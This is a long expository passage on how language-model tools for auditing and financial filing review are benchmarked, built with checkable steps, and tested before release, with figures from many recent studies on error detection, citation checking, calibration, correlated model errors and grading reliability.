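Many errors in filings are in the text. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), He, Gu and colleagues planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese financial documents. Some errors were simple, such as a date of 30 February. Others took specialist knowledge to spot, such as a confusion between two financial ratios. Still others required comparing distant passages, such as when growth was 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and classify the error correctly.

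The best model was GPT-4o, first released in 2024. Unusually for this kind of benchmark, the paper also gives scores for people.

| Type of error | GPT-4o recall | Human recall | GPT-4o precision | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 61% | 39% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 45% | 43% | 85% |
| Financial reasoning | 57% | 44% | 28% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors than people did, but more than half of its flags were wrong. A tool like this would be useful only if someone checked its flags.

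GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the planted errors and helped filter them before five experts reviewed them. The errors may therefore have been easier for it to recognise. The human scores suggest that readers can miss about half of the harder errors, which is a concern for a firm that relies on its reviewers to catch a tool's mistakes. These scores will probably stay relevant for longer than GPT-4o's, because models have improved a great deal since 2024.

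A study by He and colleagues also reports that the combined score for precision and recall fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words. A firm that tests a tool on short extracts should therefore not expect the same results on a full annual report. Extra training on the task raised the score of one smaller model, Qwen3-14B, by about 11 points.

### Statements that are consistent but misleading

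A fraudulent company can publish figures that add up. It might record next year's sales early and tell investors that revenue grew because of customer demand. FinVerBench's consistency checks would not detect this. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a test for this problem, built from SEC enforcement cases and the companies' original and corrected filings.

The test has three tasks. A model must judge whether management's explanation for a change in profit was true, decide whether a passage misleads investors, and classify a description of misconduct into one of five patterns, such as revenue timing or delayed expenses. Liu and colleagues report that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all had difficulty combining the figures, the wording and the evidence of fraud.

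Even a high score would not show that a model can detect fraud during an audit. The task of judging management's explanation gives the model the corrected figures, which exist only because someone has already discovered the problem. The classification task even includes a description of the misconduct. The passage task is closest to an auditor's position because the model has to judge the company's original wording.

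### Finding wrong XBRL tags

*FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,102 questions about 218 filings. The questions came from error messages generated by automatic rules that a data quality committee publishes to detect common mistakes in companies' XBRL tags.

One task was to find the wrong tags in part of a filing, such as a tag for "cash and cash equivalents" where the rules allow only "cash". The best model, DeepSeek-V3, included at least one correct answer in 12% of cases, with 20 attempts at each. Another task gave the model two tags and asked which of three errors connected them, for example whether the company had reversed a total and one of its parts. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time. The last task was to extract a reported figure and calculate what it should have been, and no model got more than 14% right.

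These results suggest that the models could diagnose a problem once someone had pointed to it, but could rarely find it in a long file. But the test conditions make the low scores hard to interpret. The questions averaged about 34,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while answers were limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for models that write out a calculation before answering. Two models scored zero on both the tag-finding and the diagnosis tasks, which looks more like a failure to answer in the required form than a complete inability to do the tasks. Fin-o1-14B, which did best on the calculation task, failed mostly because its answers were in the wrong format.

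All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well a current model would do with more room to work and a calculator. The scores also deserve little weight for a more practical reason: Wang and colleagues took their answer key from automatic rules, so ordinary software already finds all of these errors. A company should run those rules before it files. A language model could add more by finding tags that follow the rules but misrepresent the figure, and the benchmark has no answer key for those.

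### Checking compliance with accounting rules

Accounting rules list many disclosures that a company must make. In 2023, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues tested whether models could tell if passages in a report met a given requirement (*Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, 2025). PwC auditors in Germany supplied the answers to 100 questions on International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which many countries use, and 120 on German law.

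GPT-4 did best overall. Its average scores across eight prompts, which combine precision and recall, were 72% on the IFRS questions and 59% on the German ones. The IFRS result is weaker than it appears, because always answering "no" would have matched the auditors' answers on 82 of the 100 questions.

The other models in the study were two versions of GPT-3.5 and three of Llama 2, all obsolete. The models did better when they had to choose from fixed answers than when they could explain their reasoning. This finding may already be outdated as a guide to writing prompts because developers now train many models to reason at length before answering. A firm should therefore test fixed answers again before requiring them.

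### Agents that review a whole filing

In *FilingLoop*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task much closer to professional filing review. They reconstructed 380 rounds of SEC review involving 96 companies. All but two rounds concerned registration documents, mostly from companies preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and the other two concerned one company's annual report.

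One agent acts as the SEC reviewer. It can read the filing and earlier correspondence, but not the comments SEC staff sent in that round, and it writes its own comments. Another agent acts as the company's lawyer. It answers the comments, asks for facts about the company and edits the filing. A separate grading model compares the outcome with the staff's 3,012 actual comments, which contain 6,099 specific requests.

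For example, a company might attribute 40% revenue growth to strong demand without giving details. To get full credit, the agents have to notice the gap and obtain a breakdown. If the SEC's staff had asked for the breakdown in the filing, the agents also have to add it there, not just promise in a letter to add it later.

| Agent software | Model | Staff requests met | Rounds fully resolved | Cost per round |
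|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.6% | 3.4% | $1.03 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 4 Argon | 21.1% | 4.2% | $2.71 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% | 4.2% | $9.77 |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.0% | 4.5% | $3.56 |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.1% | 4.7% | $9.21 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.7% | 5.3% | $6.13 |
| FilingLoop, fixed instructions | GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.3% | 3.9% | $6.26 |
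| FilingLoop, instructions updated between batches | GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.0% | 5.0% | $6.63 |

These models were current in autumn 2026. In the system in the last row, a model used the scores from each batch of cases to rewrite the agents' instructions for the next. That system met more requests than any other, but only 28% of the total.

The reviewing agent's comments covered 37% of the staff's requests, and the system then met about three-quarters of those. Of the requests the system failed to meet, 88% were ones the agent had missed entirely. GPT-4 showed nearly the opposite pattern in the audit test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, where it always detected that something was wrong but had trouble correcting it. The difference is probably due more to the tasks than to the models, since comparing a figure with a list of transactions is far easier than detecting that a 200-page document lacks an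 explanation.

The 37% figure measures agreement with SEC comments, which often request more explanation rather than a correction, so it doesn't show what share of a filing's errors current agents find. Staff choose which matters to raise, and another reviewer might have written a different letter. An agent gets no credit for a valid concern that the staff didn't raise. Nobody can say what score a very good human reviewer would get without knowing how closely two SEC reviewers would agree.

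The grading may also contain errors. GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the agents, including those that used the same model, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often people would agree with its verdicts. The SEC's letters are public, so they may have been in some models' training data, which would raise the scores.

The benchmark contains no filings known to be free of problems. Zhang and colleagues excluded 93 cases that marked the end of a review, because the end of a review does not prove that a filing has no deficiencies. That reasoning is sound, but without problem-free filings, the results can't give a false positive rate for whole filings. Zhang and colleagues did measure harmful edits, such as adding a claim that the evidence did not support. The system made at least one harmful edit in 4.5% of rounds with updated instructions and in 5.8% with fixed instructions.

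A company could reasonably run such an agent on a draft before filing. For less than $10, it might identify roughly a third of the questions the SEC would ask, and its staff could reject the bad edits. An SEC reviewer could use the same agent for extra ideas but would still have to read the filing.

### Why a firm's own results may differ

The software around a model, which selects documents, gives the model tools and checks its output, can matter as much as the model, so the model benchmark score a vendor advertises may not reflect how accurate its product is. GPT-6.1 Sol met between 22% and 28% of the SEC's requests depending on the software, a wider range than four different models produced with the same software, mini-SWE-agent. *AgenticFinBench* found that the software explained more of the variation in how well agents supported their answers with evidence than the choice of model did.

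A small test can also leave a firm very unsure how many false alarms its staff would have to review. Panda's test cannot rule out a false positive rate of 8%, even for Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, the tool would raise about 80 false alarms for every 1,000 clean statements. If real errors were rare, most of its flags would be wrong.

The test documents also differ from those an auditor may handle. Panda tested models on statements from large US companies, supplied as neatly formatted text. An auditor's client may be a small company whose contracts are scanned, amended by hand or written in two languages. Models may also have memorized the published accounts of well-known companies, but they cannot have memorized a client's private contracts. He and colleagues reduced this risk by using documents published after February 2025, later than the training data of the models they tested. Newer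 models may have been trained on those documents, so the same test may not reduce the risk for them.

Benchmark scores also usually don't account for materiality, so a firm can't use them to tell whether the errors a tool missed would have mattered to its own clients.

The failures reported in these studies are easier to generalize to other documents than the scores are. When a firm tests a tool on its own documents, it should therefore include abbreviated statements, long documents and plenty of clean examples. It should also ask the vendor which model version and software produced an advertised score, and how many clean documents were in the test.

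## Building a tool whose answers can be checked

The software around a model affects accuracy so much that a firm should examine every step between the question and the answer, whether it builds a tool or buys one. Suppose an auditor asks how much of a company's debt falls due in 2027 and whether its 10-K for 2026 explains how the company will repay it. The debt note lists a bank loan of $120 million and bonds of $200 million, both due in September 2027. The balance sheet shows $210 million of cash. In their discussion of the year, managers write that the company can also draw on a $150 million credit line. But a later paragraph of the debt note gives the line's expiry date as June 2027, three months before the debts fall due.

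It is better to split the work into steps, and save an output from each one that a person can inspect, than to give a model the whole filing and a single prompt. A model given a single prompt might get everything right, but if it made a mistake, the auditor would have little idea where.

### Splitting the filing and finding the passages

The system first divides the filing into passages with fixed identifiers, such as "note 9, paragraph 4". The FRC expects these identifiers to reduce hallucination, because a model is less likely to invent a claim if it must cite a source.

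Text can go missing when a tool splits a filing into sections. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) describe a question-answering system they built for SEC filings. Each section heading in a 10-K appears twice, in the table of contents and above the section itself, and their first version picked the wrong one. As a result, it stored 40 characters of NVIDIA's risk factors instead of about 115,000. Later steps can only search what the system has stored, so a firm should check the length of every section before anyone asks a question.

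The system then searches for relevant passages. Rajpurohit and colleagues combined matching by words with matching by meaning, and a correct passage was among the top five results for 76% of 50 questions. For the other 24%, a model that saw only those five passages would have had to decline or guess. A search can also return the wrong company's passage because companies use much the same wording in their filings, as *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) points out. Filtering by company, year and section before searching helps, as does giving the model a whole section if it is short enough. In the debt example, a search for "repay" could easily miss the paragraph with the expiry date, but a model that received the whole debt note would have it.

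The strongest models also make more mistakes when they have to search for the relevant documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six leading models answered 41 questions about an invented collection of finance documents. They got 83% to 89% right when given only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when they had to search the full collection. Sánchez warns that some of the study's conclusions depend on how strictly the grading program matched answers.

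### Extracting the figures

Next, the model copies out each figure it needs, with a quotation from the passage. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested this step on 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs. Ten models, each small enough to run on one graphics card, had to give a page and a word-for-word quotation containing the figure, and a program checked that the quotation was there. Without retries or extended reasoning, the best model gave the right figure with valid evidence for 83% of the questions that had an answer, and the worst for 17%.

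The program rejected many wrong answers, but between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong and still passed, depending on the model and setup. In most of these, the model had found the right line. In the basic setup, 57% of these errors had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% came from another period or column. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the check would still miss any they did make. Nandula suggests also requiring the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units. A firm could also check the unit and period against the figure's XBRL tag, if the company tagged it correctly.

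Letting a model try again after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and for four models it significantly increased that number. A model can pass on the second attempt by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. Letting models reason at length before answering reduced the number of wrong answers that passed for all five ranked models that offered this option.

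### Calculating and judging

The debts add up to $320 million, which is $110 million more than the company's cash. Ordinary code should do this arithmetic. In a test of 100 financial calculations by Rajpurohit and colleagues, code got all of them right, while Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, got 29 right. GPT-5 got 49 of the 50 it tried, but even that error rate is needless when code costs almost nothing to run.

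Code can't detect wrong inputs or a wrong choice of formula. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that identifies which of 47 standard formulas a claim implies, finds the inputs in the filing's tables and recalculates the result. It allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding, which on $320 million would let through an error of $1.6 million. A firm can set a tighter limit based on how the filing rounds its figures. If the filing rounds the two debts and their total to the nearest million, the rounded debts should add up to within $1 million of the rounded total.

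The last part of the question, whether the filing explains how the company will repay the debt, calls for judgment. The FRC recommends a separate prompt for this, because a model that has to do several things at once may neglect some of them. Separate steps also let the firm test each one and supply accounting guidance only where the model needs it. The auditor can then accept the extracted facts and still disagree with the model's assessment of them.

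The drawback is that the judging step may receive only what the extraction step passed on. If the extraction prompt asks for the size of each credit line but not its expiry date, the model will probably conclude that the company can cover the $110 million. Someone who understands debt agreements should therefore write the list of what to extract, and the judging step should have access to the full note.

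### What a citation proves

*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of legal research reports, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the particular claim. An answer might cite management's discussion to support the claim that the company can repay its 2027 debts from its credit line. The passage exists and describes a credit line, but it doesn't support the claim, because the line will have expired by then.

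Software can easily check that a source exists, but checking that the source supports the claim is much harder. Most of the recent evidence on this comes from law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models would notice when real citations in court documents were altered. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs, because they tended to accept any page on the same topic. Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong page numbers but also flagged 35% of the correct citations,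 while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. Checking a citation to a debt note is similarly difficult, since neighbouring paragraphs describe different loans in nearly the same words.

Models are also more likely to accept a claim that a source does not address than one it contradicts. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of court decisions and 3,396 claims about them. The models accepted 4% of the claims that the decision contradicted, but 15% of those it did not address. Some of these errors occurred because the claim was true in general and the model relied on background knowledge instead of the text.

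A firm can add a model that checks whether each citation supports its claim. *GANDR* (2026) reports that one such checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that law-trained reviewers questioned, and that 80% of its flags were correct. The checker first splits an answer into separate claims, so it can't check any claim it drops at that step.

None of these checks reveals an omission, such as an expiry date missing from the answer. One solution is a form with a field for each thing the answer must cover, such as the amount due, the due date, the source of repayment and any limits on that source. The model must fill in every field or enter "not found", which makes some omissions visible. The form can't reveal a missing point if nobody thought to add a field for it.

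### Rules that reject a bad answer

Before anyone sees the answer, ordinary software can test it against fixed rules. The FRC calls a set of such rules an output schema.

| Rule | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure cites a passage that exists | A missing or invented source | A real passage that does not support the claim |
| The quotation is word for word and contains the figure | An invented quotation | The right line but the wrong column or unit |
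| The parts add up to the total | An arithmetic slip, or a part missing from the list | A loan missing from both the list and the total |
| The company and period match the question | Another company's figures | A subsidiary's figures given as the whole group's |
| Every part of the question has an answer | A skipped part | A wrong answer to that part |

A rule that checks totals needs a complete list of parts, or it will raise false alarms, as Panda's rule-based program did when some lines were missing.

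Rajpurohit and colleagues found that they needed the rule about the company. When they asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue had changed, it gave figures from a sample file about AMD, another chipmaker. The answer passed every automatic check because the software compared the answer's numbers only with the notes the model had used to write it, which were also about AMD.

They then measured this weakness by changing one figure in the source passage for each of 60 questions. Checking the model's answers against the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, while checking them against the original caught 77%. The 77% result is a best case, since a real system may not have a correct copy available. Still, a tool should check figures against a separately fetched copy of the filing or its XBRL data, not the text the model has already read.

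### When the tool should decline

Sometimes the filing does not contain the answer. Nandula included 125 questions whose answers were not in the supplied pages, and the models correctly replied "not found" to between 78% and 100% of them.

Models do worse when the wrong options look plausible. Demir asked models which of five statements described a court's ruling, removed the correct statement from 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models, mostly inexpensive, chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of these questions. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev declined 26% of the questions that did have a correct answer, compared with less than 8% for the others. A firm should measure both kinds of error, since a tool that declines too often leaves the work to the auditor.

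A tool can also answer but refer doubtful cases to a person, usually based on the model's stated confidence. This only works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. To find out, a firm can group test answers by stated confidence, as in this invented example.

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 6 | 99% |
| 88% | 300 | 24 | 92% |
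| 60% | 100 | 30 | 70% |

If the firm sends the lower two groups to a person, 400 answers need checking, and they contain 54 of the 60 errors.

Two measures summarise a table like this. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, and here it is 2.8 percentage points. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is about 0.82 here, and 0.5 would be no better than chance. A firm needs both measures, because a tool that gave 94% confidence for all 1,000 answers would have a calibration error of zero, since 940 of them are right, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

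Published results suggest that firms should not rely on a model's stated confidence without checking it. Sánchez found that GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98% on a quiz about charts, but accuracy was 97% for GPT-5.6-sol and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) advises against using stated confidence to decide when a tool should decline to answer in high-stakes work, although stated confidence was fairly informative for one of the five models tested. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated.

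A model's willingness to answer a question is some evidence that its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), reasoning models declined more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, in all sixteen combinations of model and question set. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) shows how to use confidence to decide which answers to accept when a model reads invoices and similar documents. The firm chooses a maximum error rate for accepted answers, then uses a separate set of documents to find a confidence threshold that keeps errors within that limit with a stated probability. A person reviews everything below the threshold. Like other test results, the guarantee holds only for documents similar to those tested.

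### A second model or a second run

A firm can also have another model review the answer, or run the same model several times and compare the results. The FRC suggests both. These checks help more when the models or runs make different errors. Suppose the first model gets 4% of figures wrong and the reviewing model catches 80% of those errors, leaving 0.8% of figures wrong. If the reviewer shares half of the first model's errors, it misses all of those, and catching 80% of the rest leaves 2.4% of figures wrong.

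Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

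Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten models with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. Adding weaker models to a group of leading ones made the errors more varied, but a majority vote of that mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone (93.3%). The task was to choose the better of two responses, so the figures may differ for checking a filing.

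Checking answers with a different type of model may help more. Demir halved the wrong citations from the best text-generating model by accepting its answer only when a model of Jev's type agreed, and sending the rest to a person. Many errors still got past both models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that these two types of model tend to make errors in the same places when they grade work.

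Disagreement between models is a good reason to send an answer to a person, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. In Demir and Canbaz's test, all seven models were wrong on only 8 of the 3,396 claims, so a system that referred every disagreement to a person would have caught nearly all the errors. It would also have referred many claims that most of the models got right.

Running the same model again mainly guards against random variation in its answers. When Rajpurohit and colleagues altered the figure in the source passage, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 50% to zero because every run read the same wrong figure. Average agreement among the five runs barely changed, from 55% to 59%. A second model would be more useful if it searched the original filing itself and did not see the first model's passages or answer.

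### Fixed workflows and agents

The system described so far follows the same steps every time, which makes it easier to test. But the debt note might refer to a loan agreement filed as a separate exhibit, and a fixed workflow that searches only the 10-K would not open it. An agentic system, which chooses its steps as it works, could open the agreement. It could also follow different steps each time, so the firm's tests would cover only some of the possible sequences.

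Amplified errors can also be hard to spot. If an agent misreads the debts as due in 2028, it may look for the company's plans for the wrong year, find a loan that starts in late 2027 and conclude that repayment is secure. Each later step would be reasonable given the first mistake, so a reviewer who checked only the last step would find nothing wrong.

In Sánchez's tests, models that had to search the full collection answered 92% to 100% of questions that needed two linked look-ups, but only 38% to 71% of those that needed five. GLM-5.3 scored 96% with two, which implies about 98% for each look-up. If errors were independent, it would have scored about 90% with five, but it scored 67%. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, and they may simply have been harder, since the models also did worse on them when given only the relevant documents. Still, multiplying the accuracy of each look-up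 could make a long task look more reliable than it is.

An agent can also drift from its goal during a long task. It may repeatedly summarise its earlier work to fit the context window, and the FRC warns that this can change the meaning of the original instruction. For example, "Does the filing explain how the company will repay its 2027 debts?" might become "assess whether the company can repay its debts". The agent could then produce a sound analysis of the company's finances but not report that the filing lacks this explanation.

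The system can limit drift by storing the original question word for word and comparing the final answer with it. It should also record the main intermediate results so that a reviewer can trace an error to its source. The FRC recommends removing unnecessary steps, restricting which tools the agent may use, and having software, another model or a person at a control point review the work early enough to stop errors from spreading.

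Stored results can cause errors if the system reuses them carelessly. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked about the tone of Alphabet's 10-K right after a question about NVIDIA, the answer repeated the revenue figures from the NVIDIA question. A system should label each stored result with its company, period and filing, and reuse it only if all three match the new question.

For the debt question, a firm could keep the fixed workflow and allow one exception. If a passage refers to another document, the system may open that document, extract the terms it needs and return to the calculation.

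## Testing a tool before release and monitoring it afterwards

Separate steps and citation checks make errors easier to find, but a firm can learn how often a tool makes them only by running it on documents whose correct answers the firm already knows. That test is the core of certification, which the FRC's March 2026 guidance describes as evaluating a tool's inputs, architecture and component logic, and outputs. Output testing may matter more for a language model than for other audit software, because suppliers usually don't share the training data or details of how their components work.

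### Defining the use and the pass mark

A firm certifies a tool for a particular use, such as finding refund clauses in manufacturers' English-language sales contracts. Defining the use this narrowly keeps the test small, but the firm has to test the tool again when a team auditing a software company wants to use it. A broader definition means fewer certifications, but each one takes more work.

The firm then writes down the pass mark. For the contract tool, the firm might require recall of at least 87.5%, the break-even figure in the earlier example, and a false positive rate low enough that auditors have time to read what the tool flags.

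The FRC writes of its board-minutes tool, "Perfect accuracy in these tests is not required". A firm that insisted on a perfect score would probably get one only by testing too few cases.

### Choosing the documents

The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of cases and cases aimed at known weaknesses. For the contract tool, a test set could include:

- ordinary contracts from companies of different sizes and sectors, with different terms for the same thing;
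- edge cases, such as a refund right that appears only in a later amendment;
- deliberately ambiguous contracts, where the tool should refer the question to a person;
- clean contracts, including some that look suspicious because they mention refunds only to rule them out.

Without the clean contracts, a tool that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The test documents should also resemble those the tool will handle in use, with scanned pages, stamps and rounded figures, since unrounded figures revealed some of the errors in Panda's test. If testers plant errors, they should check that the errors appear in the material the tool receives. Panda's program put 119 errors in lines that were missing from the statements given to the models, and Panda had to exclude those cases from the scores.

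Developers improve prompts by studying the errors in early tests, as the firm in the FRC's board-minutes example does. The final test needs different documents, because the prompts now fit the ones used in development. The safest approach is to reserve all the documents from some companies for the final test, since contracts from one company often share a template. If the tool fails the final test and the developers study its mistakes, they need new documents to test it again.

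### How many cases are enough

A test without errors doesn't show that a tool makes none. If a tool gets a share e of answers wrong and its errors are independent, it has a (1 − e)^n chance of getting n cases right in a row. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no errors in 59 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5%. A firm needs 299 cases without an error to lower that limit to 1%. For Panda's 43 clean statements, the formula gives 6.7%. The 8% quoted earlier is higher because it is the top of a two-sided interval, a stricter measure.

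A firm can measure recall only on documents that contain a problem. The table shows how many of these documents it needs to demonstrate a given recall with 95% confidence, meaning that a tool with exactly that recall would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. The last column shows how a tool with 95% recall would do in the test for 87.5% recall.

| Misses allowed | Problems needed to show 87.5% recall | Problems needed to show 96% recall | Chance that a tool with 95% recall passes the 87.5% test |
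|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 74 | 31% |
| 1 | 37 | 117 | 44% |
| 2 | 49 | 156 | 55% |

A test with 23 problems is cheap, but a tool with 95% recall fails it more than two-thirds of the time. A firm with a promising tool should therefore pay for a larger test.

It also has to choose the row before it starts. If it plans for 23 problems but adds 14 more after seeing one miss, to reach 37, a tool with 87.5% recall has about a 7% chance of passing instead of 5%. Repeated attempts raise the chance further. If ten versions of a tool, each with 87.5% recall, take separate 23-problem tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%.

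The calculations assume independent errors. If all 23 problem contracts use the same refund clause, the firm has in effect tested one problem.

### What added problems distort

If 5% of contracts have a problem, testers would need a random sample of about 460 to find 23 with problems, and someone competent would have to read them all. Testers therefore add known problems from past audits or plant their own, a practice statisticians call enrichment.

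Enrichment raises precision. The contract tool's precision was 33% on the client in the earlier example, but it would be 90% on a test set with equal numbers of problem and clean contracts. A firm can estimate precision in real use from the share of documents p that have a problem:

precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

Enrichment distorts accuracy too. A program that flagged everything would be 97.8% accurate on Panda's full set. A confidence threshold set on an enriched test may let through more or fewer errors than the firm intended.

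Recall and the false positive rate depend on how hard the cases are, though not on the mix. Past audits supply only problems that somebody found, so the best-hidden ones are missing. Planted problems are limited to what the tester thought of. The firm should also have people read a random sample of ordinary documents in full. The sample may contain few problems, but it gives a fair false positive rate and a rough check on p.

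### When the experts disagree

People should settle the correct answers before the tool runs, because a grader who has seen the tool's answer may be swayed by it. *VerifiQuant* (2026), which tests a system for financial calculations, took this precaution. Five finance-trained annotators independently chose which of four actions a system should take on each of 80 questions, and gave a one-sentence reason. They saw no system's output, and the researchers fixed the majority answers before scoring anything. The researchers wanted an answer key that did not just repeat their own system's rules. An audit firm's key may repeat its tool's rules in the same way if the people who wrote the prompts also write the key.

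The share of cases on which experts agree can look better than it is. Suppose two accountants each mark 10 of 100 contracts as problems, and agree on 5 problems and 85 clean contracts. They agree on 90%, but two people marking 10% of contracts at random would agree on 82%. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *VerifiQuant* uses Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders. If the experts still disagree about a contract after discussion, the firm can move it to the ambiguous group, where the tool passes if it refers the contract to a person.

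A model's answers may not show that a case is ambiguous. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, had three older OpenAI models repeat finance and accounting tasks 50 times. When the models judged the tone of financial sentences, their agreement across runs was about 97% to 98%, even on sentences that human experts had disagreed about.

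### Using a model as the grader

Expert time is expensive, so a firm may want a language model to grade the tool's answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 pitfalls of doing so, drawing on experience of validating AI systems at financial institutions. A model may give higher grades to longer answers, to output from its own model family, or to answers with confident but invented citations. Rewarding invented citations would be especially harmful in an audit, where a citation is supposed to let someone check the answer.

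A model also grades answers less reliably when it could not have answered the question itself, according to *No Free Labels* (2025), which includes 160 business and finance questions with expert answers. If the grader and the tool use similar models, the grading will therefore be least reliable on the questions the tool is most likely to get wrong. Giving the grader an expert's answer to compare against should help.

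*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the grader's own errors on a sample that people have also graded, then correcting the score:

true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose the grader accepts 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it accepts 86.4% of the tool's answers, the tool's accuracy is (0.864 − 0.40) ÷ (0.98 − 0.40), or 80%. The uncorrected score would understate the error rate by almost a third. The correction becomes unstable if the grader accepts wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, and the corrected accuracy needs a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the grader's acceptance rates and the tool's score.

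The grader's error rates may change when the tool changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same correction to different models can make comparisons between them unreliable. If two versions of a tool score almost the same, even a small leftover bias can make the worse one look better, so people should grade the cases on which the versions differ.

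### Whether repeated runs agree

Auditors will usually run a tool once on each document, so the firm needs to know whether a second run would give the same answer. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. Even at temperature zero, answers can vary because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a demonstration in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different responses in 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

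Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models 16 times on each of several financial tasks. At temperature zero, two small models gave word-for-word identical answers every time, including on questions about banks' 10-Ks. Two larger models did so in 75% and 56% of runs on those questions, and the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, in 12.5%. They conclude that the small models suit all regulated tasks, which goes too far. An auditor can accept different wording if the facts agree, and a model can give the same wrong figure in all 16 runs. They also let figures differ by 5%, which they present as reflecting materiality. SEC staff rejected exclusive reliance on that percentage in SAB 99, and a copied figure should match exactly.

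A model's decisions can also vary between runs, which matters more than variation in its wording. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents decided whether data showed that investment returns were predictable. For three recent models, two runs of the same model on identical data reached different conclusions 12%, 15% and 20% of the time.

An agent can also reach the same decision through different steps. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. It made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of them, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs quarantined the record, but only one called the tool for alerting a person. A firm that compared only the decisions would not have noticed the missing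 alerts. Some of the agreement may have come from the test software, which filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the agent's answer.

The proportion of cases with full agreement falls as the number of runs increases. Khatchadourian gives the example of a tool that chooses one answer 90% of the time and a different answer 10% of the time. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only about 43% of the time. Results from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same number of runs.

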